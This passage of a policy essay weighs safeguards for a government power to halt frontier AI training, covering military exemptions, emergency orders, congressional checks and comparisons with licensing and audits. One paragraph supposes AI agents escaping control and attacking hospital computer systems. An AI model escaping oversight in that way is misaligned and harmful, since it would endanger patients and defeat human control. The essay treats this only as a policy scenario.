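Powers also spread beyond their original purpose. Grabow (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, describes in *The Defense Production Act* how a law for wartime mobilisation became "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". Presidents of both parties have used it to subsidise favoured industries. A power to stop dangerous AI could expand in the same way if a later president decided that job losses or offensive answers were dangerous.

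The government can still intervene without a new statute. The Trump administration used export law to take Anthropic's models offline and then got OpenAI to delay a release. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report that officials gave OpenAI the "green light" for a full launch in July. They gave this approval without published standards. The think tank wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions on models, but only with disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

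Officials would find it harder to target one company with a general halt than with a power over individual models. If the law forbids every training run above 10^25 operations, they cannot easily stop Anthropic and spare OpenAI. They could still favour a company by exempting it or failing to inspect it, so the law should require them to publish exemptions and inspection records.

### Military projects

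A state with the power to stop AI development might exempt its own projects. The FRONTIER Act leaves the federal government's lawful activities out of its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. IRTAFAX reports that President Trump announced plans for an "AI Force" on 19 September 2026.

If private developers had to stop while a defence department continued, the department could rent their idle chips and hire their researchers. Within a year or two it might have the most capable AI in the country, with little public scrutiny. That would be dangerous even if the AI did exactly what officials wanted. Today governments need soldiers, police officers and clerks to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. A government that could replace many of them with AI would lose that check on its power.

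Leaving the technology with a few companies concentrates power too. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, a former Google DeepMind researcher quoted by Common Dreams, left the company and turned down offers from others because of "severe concerns about the concentration of power these labs represent". The best answer to both worries is a halt that binds companies and the state.

A moratorium would be difficult to enforce against the state. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. A moratorium would need inspectors with security clearances who could enter military data centres and report to Congress. Congress could also refuse to fund any training run above the moratorium's limit. Defence officials would object that a rival might break the rules first, but the law could let Congress lift the limit if inspectors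 found evidence that a rival had done so.

### Would the safeguards work in an emergency?

If AI agents escaped and began breaking into hospital computer systems, officials would have to act within hours. Criteria published beforehand could still guide them, but there would be no time for public comment or a full hearing.

Courts would probably rule too late to prevent a mistake. The government withdrew its June order against Anthropic after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it. American law on foreign intelligence surveillance is a better model. It lets the attorney general approve emergency wiretaps but requires an application to a judge within seven days. Congress has weakened even that safeguard by extending the deadline from 24 hours in 1978 to 72 hours and then to a week.

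Time limits do little if the president can renew the order. An emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. A congressional override is also a weak check. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has generally needed to pass a law to overrule the president, who can veto it. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress failed to override either veto.

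A stronger rule would end a halt order unless Congress approved it within a set period, such as 14 days. Congress would have to guarantee a simple-majority vote in each chamber, or a filibuster could end a necessary halt. Members would still vote under pressure and might have to rely on secret evidence from the officials they were supposed to check.

In the steel-mill case, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the framers of the Constitution may have suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". AI legislation can reduce the temptation to declare emergencies by separating two decisions. Disconnecting an escaped system is urgent, but halting training across the industry usually isn't, because a large run takes weeks. Congress could let officials freeze particular systems for a short time and reserve the decision on a general halt for itself.

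Military exemptions would be the hardest to resist in an emergency. A president facing an AI attack would want better AI to defend against it, and few members of Congress would oppose an exemption.

### Compared with disclosure, audits, liability and licensing

Lesser interventions would give officials less power, but each would prevent less:

| Measure | What it could prevent | Main error it risks |
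|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Dangers that outsiders would notice and object to | A company leaves out the worst information and reassures everyone |
| Audits | Broken promises and poor security | The auditor approves a company that meets a weak standard |
| Liability | Harms that a company can foresee and afford | Payment comes too late, or fear of lawsuits deters useful products |
| Licensing | Training or release of models that officials judge unsafe | Officials approve a dangerous model or block a harmless one |
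| Moratorium | New training above the limit, including dangers that tests would miss | It stops harmless models and leaves existing ones in use |

Disclosure could start soonest, because Congress could copy existing state and European requirements. But Khan warns that under OpenAI's blueprint a company would write its own report and decide what to withhold, and that the annual audit would check the company against its own safety framework. The government would have to test models before release but could not block them, and a company could release a model if the testers missed their deadline. Anthropic's rival proposal is much stronger because it would let the government block or reverse a deployment, but it would not stop a dangerous model from causing harm inside the company during training.

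Whether a moratorium is better than licensing depends on how good the tests are and how common dangerous models are. Suppose companies plan 100 large training runs, two of which would cause a disaster, and licensing officials can spot 80% of the dangerous runs in advance but wrongly reject 10% of the harmless ones. Licensing would allow 0.4 disasters on average and stop about 10 harmless runs. A moratorium would stop all 100 runs, which would be justified if a disaster were at least 220 times as bad as losing a harmless run. If officials could spot only 20% of the dangerous runs, that threshold would fall to about 55. If they could spot 80% but only one run in 10,000 were dangerous, it would rise to about 45,000.

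These numbers are invented, and they apply only if the moratorium prevents the disasters instead of postponing them. But they show why people who agree that AI could be dangerous can disagree about a halt. Someone who trusts the tests will prefer licensing, which is also closer to what voters told the AI Policy Institute they wanted. But if you think evaluators cannot yet recognise a dangerous model, you will see a licence as little more than a guess that the model is safe.

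The lesser measures also take time to build. Khan warns that overriding state AI laws before federal evaluators have working methods could leave a period with no effective rules. A compute limit could take effect sooner because it does not depend on those methods. This is the best argument for a short moratorium while a regulator gets ready, as long as the law ends the moratorium if the regulator has not started work by a set date.
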